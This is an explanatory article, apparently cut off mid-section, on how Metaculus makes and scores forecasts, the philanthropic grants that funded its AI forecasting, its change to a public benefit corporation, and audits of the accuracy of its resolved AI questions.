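# Metaculus's AI forecasts and the philanthropic grants behind them

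## How Metaculus makes and scores a forecast

Metaculus is a public website where people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015, though Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a later statement of its plans, gives 2016 as the launch year. Thousands of people forecast there. Artificial intelligence is one of the site's main subjects, and the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has provided much of the money for that work.

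Metaculus users forecast by setting a slider to a probability, and they stake nothing. The site resembles a prediction market such as Polymarket, but on a market, traders who think an event is likelier than its price implies buy shares in it, which moves the price. According to *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus's account of its method, people take part for the yearly leaderboards, the medals and the cash prizes in tournaments, and because they like being right. For years, users earned Metaculus points, partly for beating a 50% guess and partly for beating one another. In November 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with two scores, one for each comparison. Under tournament rules from March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total score against the other entrants, so a forecaster with twice another's total wins four times as much money.

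Because Metaculus forecasts carry no stakes, users cannot choose how much to bet. The essay *Metaculus and medians* reproduces a commenter's complaint that a person bluffing about a topic therefore counts as much as an expert. On a market, the expert could bet more money. Metaculus has partly addressed this by using a median, which a few wild forecasts barely shift, and for some years it also used a second aggregate that gave extra weight to users with good records. Only the median still appears on the question pages.

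### From proposal to resolution

Any logged-in user can propose a question, and staff write many. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording, according to Metaculus's general FAQ. They want a question that readers would settle the same way before and after the event.

In one AI question from 2021, users had to forecast the best object-detection result on COCO, in box average precision, as of 14 June 2021. COCO is a collection of photographs on which researchers test programs that find and label objects. Box average precision measures, on a scale up to 100, how well the boxes a program draws fit the objects in the picture. The wording specified a quantity, a measure and a date, which a question about whether computer vision would "advance rapidly" would not have done.

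Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators rule by the written criteria and give little weight to the background paragraphs if the two conflict. Metaculus strongly discourages changing the criteria after a question opens, because a change could alter the question that earlier forecasters answered.

The COCO question was continuous, meaning its answer was a number. On a continuous question, the user draws a probability curve over a range by combining up to five bell-like components. If an end of the range is open, the user can also put some probability beyond it. Date questions work the same way, including the site's best-known AI question, on when the first general AI system will arrive. A binary question resolves yes or no and needs only one probability. Metaculus also runs multiple-choice questions, groups of related questions on one page, and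 conditional pairs, in which users forecast one event twice, first assuming that another event happens and then assuming that it does not.

Users can revise a forecast until the close date. On the COCO question, 35 people entered 83 forecasts. The site's performance-weighted aggregate had a median of 57.36, close to the record at the time, and put half its probability between 57.32 and 57.61. Then a new paper beat the record, and the question resolved at 58.70. The aggregate had put 97% of its probability below that figure. The forecast was good in that its median missed by about 2%, but it was badly overconfident. How much the overconfidence matters depends on the scoring rule.

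Only administrators can resolve a question. If the facts are unclear, they can rule it Ambiguous. Since April 2023, they can also annul a question if the facts are clear but the wording is at fault. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition failed because researchers define ignition differently. For unusually important questions, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to rule. Ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored, so the site's accuracy records leave out questions whose wording proved unworkable. This limits what the records show about AI forecasting, because the meaning of terms such as "general AI" is disputed.

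### The two aggregates

The Community Prediction is the number that most readers see. To compute it for a binary question, Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest (n = N). Each forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the Community Prediction is the weighted median, which is the probability with half of the total weight on either side. For continuous questions, Metaculus uses the same weights to combine users' probability distributions into one.

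These weights fall steeply as forecasts age. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 8,000 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest twelve together hold about half of the total. A dozen people who change their minds can therefore move the combined forecast a long way, though one person with an unusual view can hardly move it. This helps the forecast respond quickly to news, but it also means that a combined forecast from 1,000 people may depend mainly on the several dozen who forecast most recently.

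Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. It excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default. It also now withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, unless the user changes that setting. This removes outdated forecasts from questions that stay open for years.

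This procedure does not reward forecasters for a good record. The Metaculus Prediction, launched in 2017, calibrated and weighted each user by past accuracy, then extremised the result, which means pushing it away from 50%. The argument for extremising is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If several people with different evidence all arrive at 70%, the combined evidence probably supports more than 70%. Metaculus describes its own model only in outline, but one simple way to extremise is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

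Extremising improves a forecast when the crowd is underconfident but worsens it when the crowd is overconfident. In Metaculus's analysis of its AI questions, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred found that the Metaculus Prediction did better than the Community Prediction on binary questions and slightly worse on continuous ones. An explanation given in the discussion that followed was that the crowd had already been overconfident on the worst continuous questions, and extremising made that worse. Across all subjects, the gain from extremising could be tiny. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

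Metaculus retired the weighted aggregate in November 2024, a month after the site rewrite announced in *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024). Its record is still available in the site's Aggregation Explorer. A "Metaculus" forecast quoted today is almost certainly the Community Prediction, but older studies often scored the weighted aggregate.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

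The simplest measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while picking probabilities at random scores a worse 0.33 on average. Always answering 50% is the usual baseline for binary questions, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have been more accurate by doing that.

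For its own leaderboards Metaculus relies on the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln P(outcome)

Higher log scores are better, and the maximum is 0. A 50% forecast scores −0.69. Because negative numbers confused users, Metaculus rescales the result into a "Baseline score", 100 × (log₂ P(outcome) + 1), which gives 0 for a 50% forecast and 100 for certainty in the right answer.

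Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best average score should report exactly what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. For example, if the score were just the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believed a fair die had a 17% chance of landing on six could raise their average score from 0.72 to 0.80 by reporting 5% instead.

The log and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a log score of −4.6 and a forecast of 99.9% has −6.9. The Brier scores for the same two mistakes are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus prefers the log score because it cares about rare and consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% is large.

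A forecast on Metaculus changes over time, so the site averages the score over the life of the question. If S is any scoring rule, p(t) the forecast standing at time t, and the question runs from t₀ to t₁, then

time-averaged score = 1/(t₁ − t₀) × ∫ S(p(t), o) dt

with the integral running from t₀ to t₁. Take a question that is open for ten days and resolves yes. A forecaster says 30% for the first six days and 80% for the last four. The Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 in the first stretch and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 in the second, and the average is (6 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.04)/10 = 0.31. The average log score is −0.81. Both are worse than always saying 50%, even though the forecaster ended up on the right side with some confidence. Had the switch to 80% come after two days, the Brier score would have been 0.13. Anyone who scored only the final forecast would have got 0.04 in either case. Published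 accuracy figures can therefore differ widely on the same questions, depending on when the analyst takes the reading.

If a question resolves before its scheduled close, Metaculus counts the remaining days in the average with a Baseline score of zero. Metaculus' current *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Without the zeros, a forecaster could raise their score by predicting a near-certain yes early and lowering the forecast later.

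The older edition of the FAQ gives the example of an employee who faces a risky review in the first week of the year. Without the zeros, someone who forecasts the dismissal honestly expects a score of +36, and someone who games the rule expects +68. With the zeros, the honest forecaster expects +56 and the other expects +48. Many AI questions have the same form as the Moon question ("before 2030"), so a person who foresaw an early breakthrough may gain few points on the leaderboard.

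### Scoring a number or a date

For continuous questions the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Metaculus first rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result at or below x, and let 1{y ≤ x} equal 1 if the actual result y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. Then, with the integral running from 0 to 1,

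CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The expression inside the integral is a Brier score. One can treat a continuous forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every threshold ("Will the result be at most 40? At most 41?"), and the CRPS is the average of their Brier scores. Lower is again better. The log score for a continuous forecast is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's curve at the actual result.

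The baseline for continuous questions is a uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the range. On the rescaled range a uniform curve has height 1 everywhere, so its log score is ln 1 = 0 and anything positive beats it. (Where a range has open ends, Metaculus sets aside 5% for each of them and lowers the baseline slightly.)

Suppose a benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and a forecaster spreads all their probability evenly between 40 and 60. On the rescaled range, their probability density is 5 between 0.4 and 0.6.

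| Actual result | CRPS, forecaster | CRPS, uniform | Log score, forecaster | Log score, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.083 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.167 | 0.123 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.417 | 0.286 | −4.6 | 0 |

If the result is 50, the forecaster scores far better than the uniform guess on both measures. If it is 70, the forecaster has missed by ten points. The CRPS treats this as a moderate error, because most of the implied threshold forecasts were still right, and the penalty grows as the result moves further away. The log score depends only on the height of the curve at the result, so 70 and 95 score the same. That score would be minus infinity, but Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of every curve, which makes it ln 0.01, or −4.6. A narrow forecast that just misses, like the one on COCO, therefore scores fairly well on the CRPS and poorly on the log score. The choice of score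 alone can change an assessment of AI forecasts.

CRPS and Brier scores both run from 0 to 1, but they are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. The uniform forecast's CRPS ranges from 0.083, if the result falls in the middle of the range, to 0.333, if it falls at either end. It averaged 0.172 on the AI questions that Metaculus analysed. A score of 0.2 is therefore better than the baseline on binary questions but typically worse than the baseline on continuous ones.

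### What a Brier score near 0.21 can mean

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. *Less Noise, More Truth* claims that the Community Prediction is calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative or guarantee a low Brier score. If 40% of all questions resolve yes, a person who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish one question from another.

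Suppose an event has a true probability p, in the loose sense of the best estimate that anyone could make with the information available, and the forecaster says exactly p. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This comes to 0.09 at p = 90%, 0.16 at 80%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%. A more skilled forecaster cannot lower these figures, because they come from the uncertainty of the events. If the forecaster reports q instead of p, the expected score becomes p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is the forecaster's error, and it is zero only when they report the true probability, which is why the Brier score is proper.

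An observed score combines the two terms, so nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it is the forecaster's error. A flawless forecaster whose questions all have true probabilities of 30% or 70% will average 0.21. So will a very weak one who says 55% for events that are 95% likely, with 0.05 coming from the uncertainty of the events and 0.16 from the forecaster's error.

Critics later noted that Metaculus's Brier score of 0.207 on binary AI questions was close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average score no better than 0.207 on questions with a true probability between 30% and 70%, and said it suspected that AI questions were harder than most. The math is correct, but it doesn't show that the questions were that hard, which would take evidence other than the score.

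Beating the baseline of always saying 50% does not prove skill either, because that is easy wherever most questions resolve the same way. If one event in ten happens, a person who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without studying any of the questions. A calibration chart is more informative because it compares the stated probabilities with what happened, but it needs many questions. Sixty-four resolved questions sorted into ten bands leave about six per band. If six events each have a 70% chance, three or fewer will happen about a quarter of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often look poorly calibrated.

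## The grants and the change to a public benefit corporation

Metaculus has no trading fees to pay its staff, so it has depended heavily on grants. Open Philanthropy lists five awards to it, totaling just under $11.9 million.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Programme named in the award notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Work on forecasting the future of machine learning | Potential risks from advanced AI |
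| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Improving the forecasting platform and services | Global catastrophic risks |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Improving the online forecasting platform | Global catastrophic risks |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Improving the online forecasting platform | Forecasting |
| Probably after April 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing large language models with human forecasters | Potential risks from advanced AI |

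The three platform grants add up to $11.25 million, about 95% of the total. The date of the $532,400 grant is an inference from Open Philanthropy's list, which runs from newest to oldest and has this grant at the top, above the one from April 2024. The date also fits the timing of the contests, which began in the third quarter of 2024 according to Metaculus (2025).

### What Open Philanthropy was paying for

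The date and amount of the first award come from *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The award was a contract, which Open Philanthropy does not usually publish. Carl Shulman, an outside investigator who was not on the full-time staff, recommended it. Open Philanthropy barred outside investigators from recommending awards to organisations they were affiliated with. The contract was for a set of forecasts on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, which Prieto (2023) describes in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. These forecasts became the Forecasting AI Progress tournament.

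The platform grants had a broader purpose. Open Philanthropy said it expected the $5.5 million to lead to better planning tools for itself, its grantees and many others, which would help with extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, for example. It said it hoped the 2023 grant would lead to more accurate and better calibrated forecasts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, so that people working on those subjects would make better decisions. Open Philanthropy's notice for the next grant, *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, has nearly the same wording, and adds that Metaculus has a strong track record and offers forecasting services directly to organisations.

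AI was therefore one of several purposes, and the totals don't show its share. The two awards only for AI work total $632,400, about 5% of the money. That is a minimum, since some of the $11.25 million also supported AI forecasting, but much of the platform money can't sensibly be divided by subject. For example, an engineer who improves the tool for drawing probability curves improves it for questions about both AI benchmarks and disease outbreaks.

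In Metaculus's account of 2022, Dempsey, the chief executive at the time, described the $5.5 million as core funding, meaning money for the organisation's general work. Metaculus doubled its staff that year and rewrote nearly all of its software. It also launched 13 tournaments with $77,500 in prizes, including $25,000 for one on biosecurity. Even if Open Philanthropy had paid for every prize, they would have used only 1.4% of the grant. Dempsey named the year's main forecasting themes as public health, biosecurity and nuclear risk, particularly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. AI came up in a project on long-run trends, which included global investment in AI, and in a report on AI in the American and Chinese systems for controlling nuclear weapons.

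Open Philanthropy's own categories don't settle the matter either. The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, made the 2022 and 2023 grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. In February 2024 it announced a separate forecasting programme in the post *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Coefficient Giving, 2024). The programme aimed to produce accurate forecasts on questions that mattered to decision-makers and to get more of them to use forecasts. The April 2024 grant came from this programme, but Open Philanthropy's list now also puts the older platform grants under "Forecasting", along with the 2019 contract, which the original notice assigned to AI risk. Someone who added up the AI awards by the labels in the list would miss that contract and count only $532,400.

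The $532,400 came through a call for proposals on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of how well AI agents perform consequential tasks from real jobs, and said it would consider restricted grants to projects inside for-profit companies. A restricted grant pays only for the named project, which for Metaculus was a series of tournaments comparing language models with people. This makes the grant much easier to classify than the money for the platform.

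### The 2022 charter

Metaculus made the $5.5 million public on 28 July 2022, in a post by Gaia (2022), in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*. In September, Dempsey announced that the company had become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter names public purposes that its directors must weigh. Metaculus wrote three commitments into its charter:

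- to help the forecasting and forecasting research communities grow and learn;
- to support people and organisations serving the public good by informing their decisions;
- to give the public more access to information about forecasts of public interest.

Dempsey said the team would report on these commitments every year. She explained the change by saying that Metaculus worked with nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics, and that the new structure better reflected its values and what it already did.

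It is unclear whether the grant caused the change. Dempsey's review puts the charter change "shortly after" the grant, but neither Dempsey nor Open Philanthropy described the new charter as a condition of the money. Years later, in a call for proposals on AI and forecasting, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the grantmaker told applicants that it preferred nonprofits and that for-profit organisations would have to meet a higher standard. A public benefit corporation, however, is still a for-profit organisation. The order of events is consistent with a condition, a voluntary gesture towards the funder, or a plan that Metaculus already had.

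### What the legal form requires

A public benefit corporation has shareholders and can distribute profits to them. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, its directors must consider the purposes in the charter alongside the owners' financial interests. For example, if Metaculus turned down a profitable offer to put its forecasts behind a paywall, its directors could cite the third commitment in their defence. The directors largely decide how much weight to give the purposes.

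Staff can own part of a public benefit corporation. In a recruitment post, Dan, who had just become Metaculus's chief technology officer, promised competitive salaries and equity under the new charter and described the company as "well funded by Open Philanthropy". Employees could therefore gain financially if Metaculus became more valuable, which they could not have done if it had become a charity.

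The charter commitments contain no targets or deadlines, and none of them mentions AI. Metaculus could stop asking about AI and still comply by publishing forecasts on other subjects. The commitments also do not require it to publish how accurate its AI forecasts have been. In the same announcement, Metaculus named four focus areas (biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI) and promised a team for AI forecasting, but it did not list either among the charter commitments, so the charter would allow it to drop both.

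The commitments are also in some tension when Metaculus works for private clients. By the end of 2022 it had built private spaces where an organisation could forecast confidentially. If a health charity used one to plan its spending, that would serve the second commitment, on informing decisions, but it would not give the public more access to forecasts.

### The yearly reports

States differ on whether a public benefit corporation must report every year. In Minnesota, it must file a report on the previous calendar year before 1 April, or the Secretary of State revokes its status. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires only a statement to shareholders at least every two years. Metaculus did not mention its state of registration in the announcement, but its promise of yearly reports went beyond what some states would have required.

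The closest thing to a first report is Dempsey's review of 2022. This chief executive's letter mentions the charter and has a lot of detail on tournaments, publications, partners and new features, but it doesn't assess progress on each of the three commitments. The update that Metaculus published in February 2025 covers about eight months and is mainly addressed to users, with news of contests, partners and site features. Metaculus may have reported privately to its shareholders, but the public, who were supposed to benefit, seem to have received no yearly review for 2023 or any later year.

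Metaculus still listed all three commitments on its "About" page when the site had about 1.9 million predictions, nearly twice as many as when it changed its charter.

### The AI forecasting team

The plan for an AI team was more concrete than the charter. Metaculus promoted Lawrence Phillips from senior machine learning engineer to AI Forecasting Lead. It advertised for a quantitative research analyst, an AI forecasting research analyst and a machine learning engineer to work under him. It also said Phillips would soon publish a detailed roadmap.

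According to the team's job descriptions, the research analyst would write informative questions about AI, run tournaments and work with Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, its paid forecasters with strong records. The quantitative analyst would build models to help anticipate AI progress and its effects. Both would have addressed a weakness in the site's AI forecasting, since a crowd can only forecast questions that somebody has written, and writing good questions about AI takes technical knowledge.

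Dempsey counted AI forecasting among the four teams that Metaculus built during 2022, along with leadership, engineering and design. "AI forecasting" at Metaculus then meant people making forecasts about AI, but by 2025 it often meant AI systems making forecasts about other subjects. The February 2025 update has no news of a team under that name, and the AI work it describes is mostly a quarterly contest in which programs compete as forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research that covers 11 analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, is about how well AI systems forecast and how to make them better at it.

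Metaculus continued to ask about AI itself. In early 2025 it introduced an experimental index of how ready the world would be for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in 2030. "Readiness" is too vague for a single question, so the index combines forecasts on several narrower ones. Each question has a direction and a weight, which determine whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the index and by how much. It is unclear whether the people hired in 2022 had any part in the index, and the change in emphasis doesn't show that Metaculus disbanded their team.

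### Opening the code

The platform grants paid for software that at first only Metaculus could inspect. In June 2024, Turan (2024), by then the chief executive, announced that the company would make its code open source in the third quarter, which would let anyone read it, report faults and propose changes.

Turan said that the company had considered this before he arrived but had worried about security, that outsiders would find the code hard to follow, and that forecasters might game the scores. The scoring system introduced in November 2023 had since run without problems, and he concluded that the benefits now outweighed the risks. He hoped for help from researchers who wanted to use past data to test methods of combining forecasts, and from nonprofits that wanted their own forecasting sites.

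Metaculus opened the code when it released the rewritten site, its second near-total rewrite in about two years. It reported that by February 2025 a third of the people contributing code came from outside the company and a dozen organisations had copied the repository. These figures show interest but are weak evidence of use, because copying a repository takes only a few clicks and running a forecasting site takes staff and forecasters. One commenter on Turan's announcement, whose own group published all its code, knew of nobody who had copied and run the group's main web applications. He thought Metaculus would be more useful to others if it split off parts such as the display of probability curves. Another commenter knew of several organisations looking for this kind of system to run internally.

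Open code lets people who rely on the AI forecasts check how the site calculates the Community Prediction and the scores. It doesn't help them check the wording of a question or the ruling on its outcome, which are often the harder part for AI questions. Turan also reserved the right to sell proprietary products to companies, arguing that forecasting would be more widely used if Metaculus turned it into a product and earned revenue from it.

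### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It stopped accepting proposals on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive from 30 March, though it says it will still make "key forecasting grants" through other funds such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason in either notice.

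The closure matters to Metaculus because the fund had succeeded the programme that made its last platform grant. Metaculus can still apply to Coefficient Giving, but its proposals may now have to compete with other ways of reducing risks from AI or pandemics. That would favour its work on AI over general maintenance of a site that also covers elections and space travel. Coefficient Giving also wrote in the call for proposals that it expected AI systems to match or beat the best human forecasters soon, and to make forecasting much cheaper. If it is right, a grantmaker has less reason to pay for a large human crowd, except perhaps as a standard of comparison. Coefficient Giving counted Metaculus's contests among the existing benchmarks that any new test of forecasting accuracy would have to improve on.

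Open Philanthropy's list, as of late 2025, contains no platform grant after April 2024. The forum essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* claims, without a source, that Metaculus "continues to receive millions of dollars per year". This fits 2022 to 2024 well, but it would be true of later years only if Metaculus received a grant missing from the list or money from someone else.

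Coefficient Giving has been a customer too. Its Abundance & Growth Fund commissioned a report, published in September 2025, in which Pro Forecasters predicted the budgets of the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. The report, which was not about AI, shows that the grantmaker could pay Metaculus for forecasts without going through the Forecasting Fund.

### Paid services

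Metaculus began selling forecasting services directly to organisations in 2020, before the large grants arrived. The pandemic and an uncertain political climate had increased interest in forecasting. The company credited these services with bringing in new funding and users.

Metaculus was trying to expand its business several months before the Forecasting Fund closed. In September 2025, it advertised for a head of consulting services to find clients, manage projects and build a team, and said the work would provide "a sustainable revenue stream" for its mission. The version posted as *Metaculus is Hiring a Head of Consulting Services* (christian, 2025) offered a base salary of $200,000 to $250,000, plus performance pay and equity. The upper figure is about an eleventh of the 2024 platform grant, a substantial commitment to one post. Metaculus said that it already had possible deals waiting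 and that governments, think tanks and companies were showing more interest, though it had good reason to sound optimistic in a job advertisement.

By July 2026, the main services on Metaculus's page for partners were private copies of the platform for rent, Pro Forecasters for hire and workshops for an organisation's experts. Metaculus presents the private copies as a way to combine what people across an organisation know. It says its Pro Forecasters give clients written reasoning along with probabilities. That reasoning can make their work more useful than the public forecast on an AI question, which may come with no explanation beyond the comments.

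AI developers are potential customers as well. Metaculus offers to test language models and forecasting bots on custom questions, and to run public or private tournaments between bots. It can now sell this kind of work, which Open Philanthropy supported with $532,400.

In the 2024–25 season, eight Metaculus Pro Forecasters supplied regular forecasts on respiratory diseases to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates ran a $25,000 contest with Metaculus in early 2025, partly to find talented recruits, and more than 17,000 people registered. Metaculus does not give the value of either arrangement in its update, and not all partnerships are paid contracts. Without revenue figures, readers cannot tell whether paid services have replaced the platform grants or how much they contribute to the public questions about AI.

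## Audits of resolved AI questions, 2021 to 2023

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published an audit of Metaculus's AI forecasts in July 2021. Vasco Grilo published another in March 2023, and Metaculus published its own in May 2023 in response to critics. The three audits describe only the site's early record, since none covers questions that resolved after mid-2023.

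### Dillon's audit of July 2021

In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions and their implications for AI timelines*, Dillon collected 259 questions, 169 from the site's category for AI and machine learning and 90 from a separate AI section. For each one, he took the Community Prediction a quarter of the way from the opening date to the closing date. A later reading would have included forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. At that point, though, the median question in the separate AI section had only 12 predictions, against 39 elsewhere.

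He analysed 64 resolved questions: 41 binary, 16 numeric and 7 with a date as the answer. The binary questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date, which was always less than a year away and typically within about 11 weeks. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.2027, against 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 developments would happen, but only 11 did. Dillon calculated that if the probabilities had been right, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only about 2.5%. When he replaced the median forecast with the 25th percentile of users' forecasts, the expected number fell to 13.7 and the chance of 11 or fewer rose to 25%. The results therefore fit somewhat lower probabilities quite well.

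The Brier score does not reflect this shortfall. If the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right, its expected score would have been 0.2032, almost the same as the score it got. This is possible because when an event fails to happen, the score improves on a low forecast and worsens on a high one, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to half of its questions and 70% to the rest. If it is calibrated, half of the events happen and its average score is 0.21. If none of the 30% events happen and only 40% of the 70% events do, the two halves score 0.09 and 0.33, which also average 0.21, although the crowd expected two and a half times as many events as occurred.

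The score of 0.2027 for those 41 questions isn't impressive either. Someone who said 27% every time, which was the share of developments that happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody knew that share beforehand. But the crowd expected too many developments, and this error cancelled out whatever it gained by telling likely developments from unlikely ones.

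The crowd did worse on the numeric questions. If its forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the results should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its distributions, but only 2 of the 16 did. If the questions were independent and each result had a 50% chance of falling outside that range, the chance of 14 or more doing so would be (120 + 16 + 1)/65,536, or about 0.2%. If the 16 questions contained only as much information as eight independent ones, the equivalent chance of seven or more falling outside would be about 3.5%, which still makes overconfidence a better explanation than bad luck.

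Eight results showed much faster (or less safe) progress than the crowd's middle range, and six showed much slower progress. The two results inside that range both came from questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which a forecaster can answer fairly well by extending the trend. Forecasting how many machines would reach a given speed on Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark, was harder because the answer also depended on whether people would keep using the benchmark.

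Some forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of AI research. Performance on one task did not improve as much as expected, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. On another question, a team met the technical requirements but had not submitted its work to a journal, which the question also required. Bitcoin mining raised the price of graphics chips, which made a forecast that depended on that price inaccurate.

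Of the seven date questions that had resolved, six did so earlier than the crowd's median, five of them before its 25th percentile. This doesn't show that progress had repeatedly outrun the crowd's expectations, because a question about when something will happen normally resolves only once it has happened. In 2021 the questions with late answers were still open, so the resolved ones looked early. Dillon therefore took all 41 date questions, open and resolved, and calculated how likely the crowd had thought each was to resolve by then.

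| Crowd's probability of resolution by mid-2021 | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The crowd gave 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving. Its probabilities imply that between 5.75 and 8.5 of them would resolve. Four did, or five counting one that commenters thought should already have resolved. With the open questions included, the crowd appears to have slightly overestimated progress rather than underestimated it.

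Dillon found only weak evidence of a bias towards expecting developments too soon, and Open Philanthropy's later tournament analysis called his result inconclusive. Hobbhahn's *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (2022) gave a more favourable assessment. It examined the crowd's forecasts from December 2020 and January 2021 on 22 questions about computing power, research papers, benchmark records and economic measures, and judged their accuracy and calibration generally decent. With samples this small, the choice of questions could account for much of the difference.

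### Grilo's comparison with other subjects

Dillon had looked only at AI, but Grilo compared AI questions with those on all subjects, using data from 13 March 2023. On Metaculus's track record page, which can average scores over the whole life of each question, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 for all subjects and 0.237 for the category "artificial intelligence". Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random. His own calculation, which left out groups of related questions, gave 0.151 for all subjects (1,374 questions) and 0.230 for AI (33 questions).

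Grilo also looked for features of AI questions that were associated with poor forecasts. He tested 17, and only one correlated significantly with the Brier score at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. If anything, scores were worse on questions with more predictions, perhaps because people return more often to questions where the evidence keeps changing.

The argument about chance began in the same month. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, drew attention to the site's AGI dates, and another forum user, Guy Raveh, replied that such forecasts "aren't more reliable than chance". Grilo did not think people should ignore them, but he suggested that Raveh might have had these Brier scores in mind:

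| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction was no better on AI questions than saying 50% every time, though it was still much better than that on other subjects. But only 13 AI questions had a year-ahead score. If those scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, their average would have a standard error of about 0.055, and the crowd's long-run score could easily be 0.20 or 0.30. The rows also cover different questions, since only questions that were open for a year can have a year-ahead score. This may be why the Metaculus Prediction seems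 more accurate further from the outcome.

Counting back from the resolution date also creates a bias against sceptical forecasts. Suppose there are ten questions, each about whether a different breakthrough will happen by 2040. Each breakthrough has a 30% chance overall and a 10% chance of coming in the first three years, and the crowd correctly forecasts 30% for each. After three years, one question on average has resolved yes, with a Brier score of 0.49. The other nine are still open, so the audit excludes them. If the auditor waited until 2040, the crowd's expected score would be 0.21.

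Metaculus's AI questions were vulnerable to this problem. Of the 199 Grilo found in the category, only 50 had resolved, and the average closing date was in 2043. A question asking whether something would happen by 2040 could usually enter his sample only if the event had already happened. Dillon's binary questions, which all had horizons of less than a year, were much less affected.

In April 2023, Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tried a baseline that used some past data. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a yes from earlier results:

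probability = (1 + earlier questions resolved yes)/(2 + earlier questions resolved)

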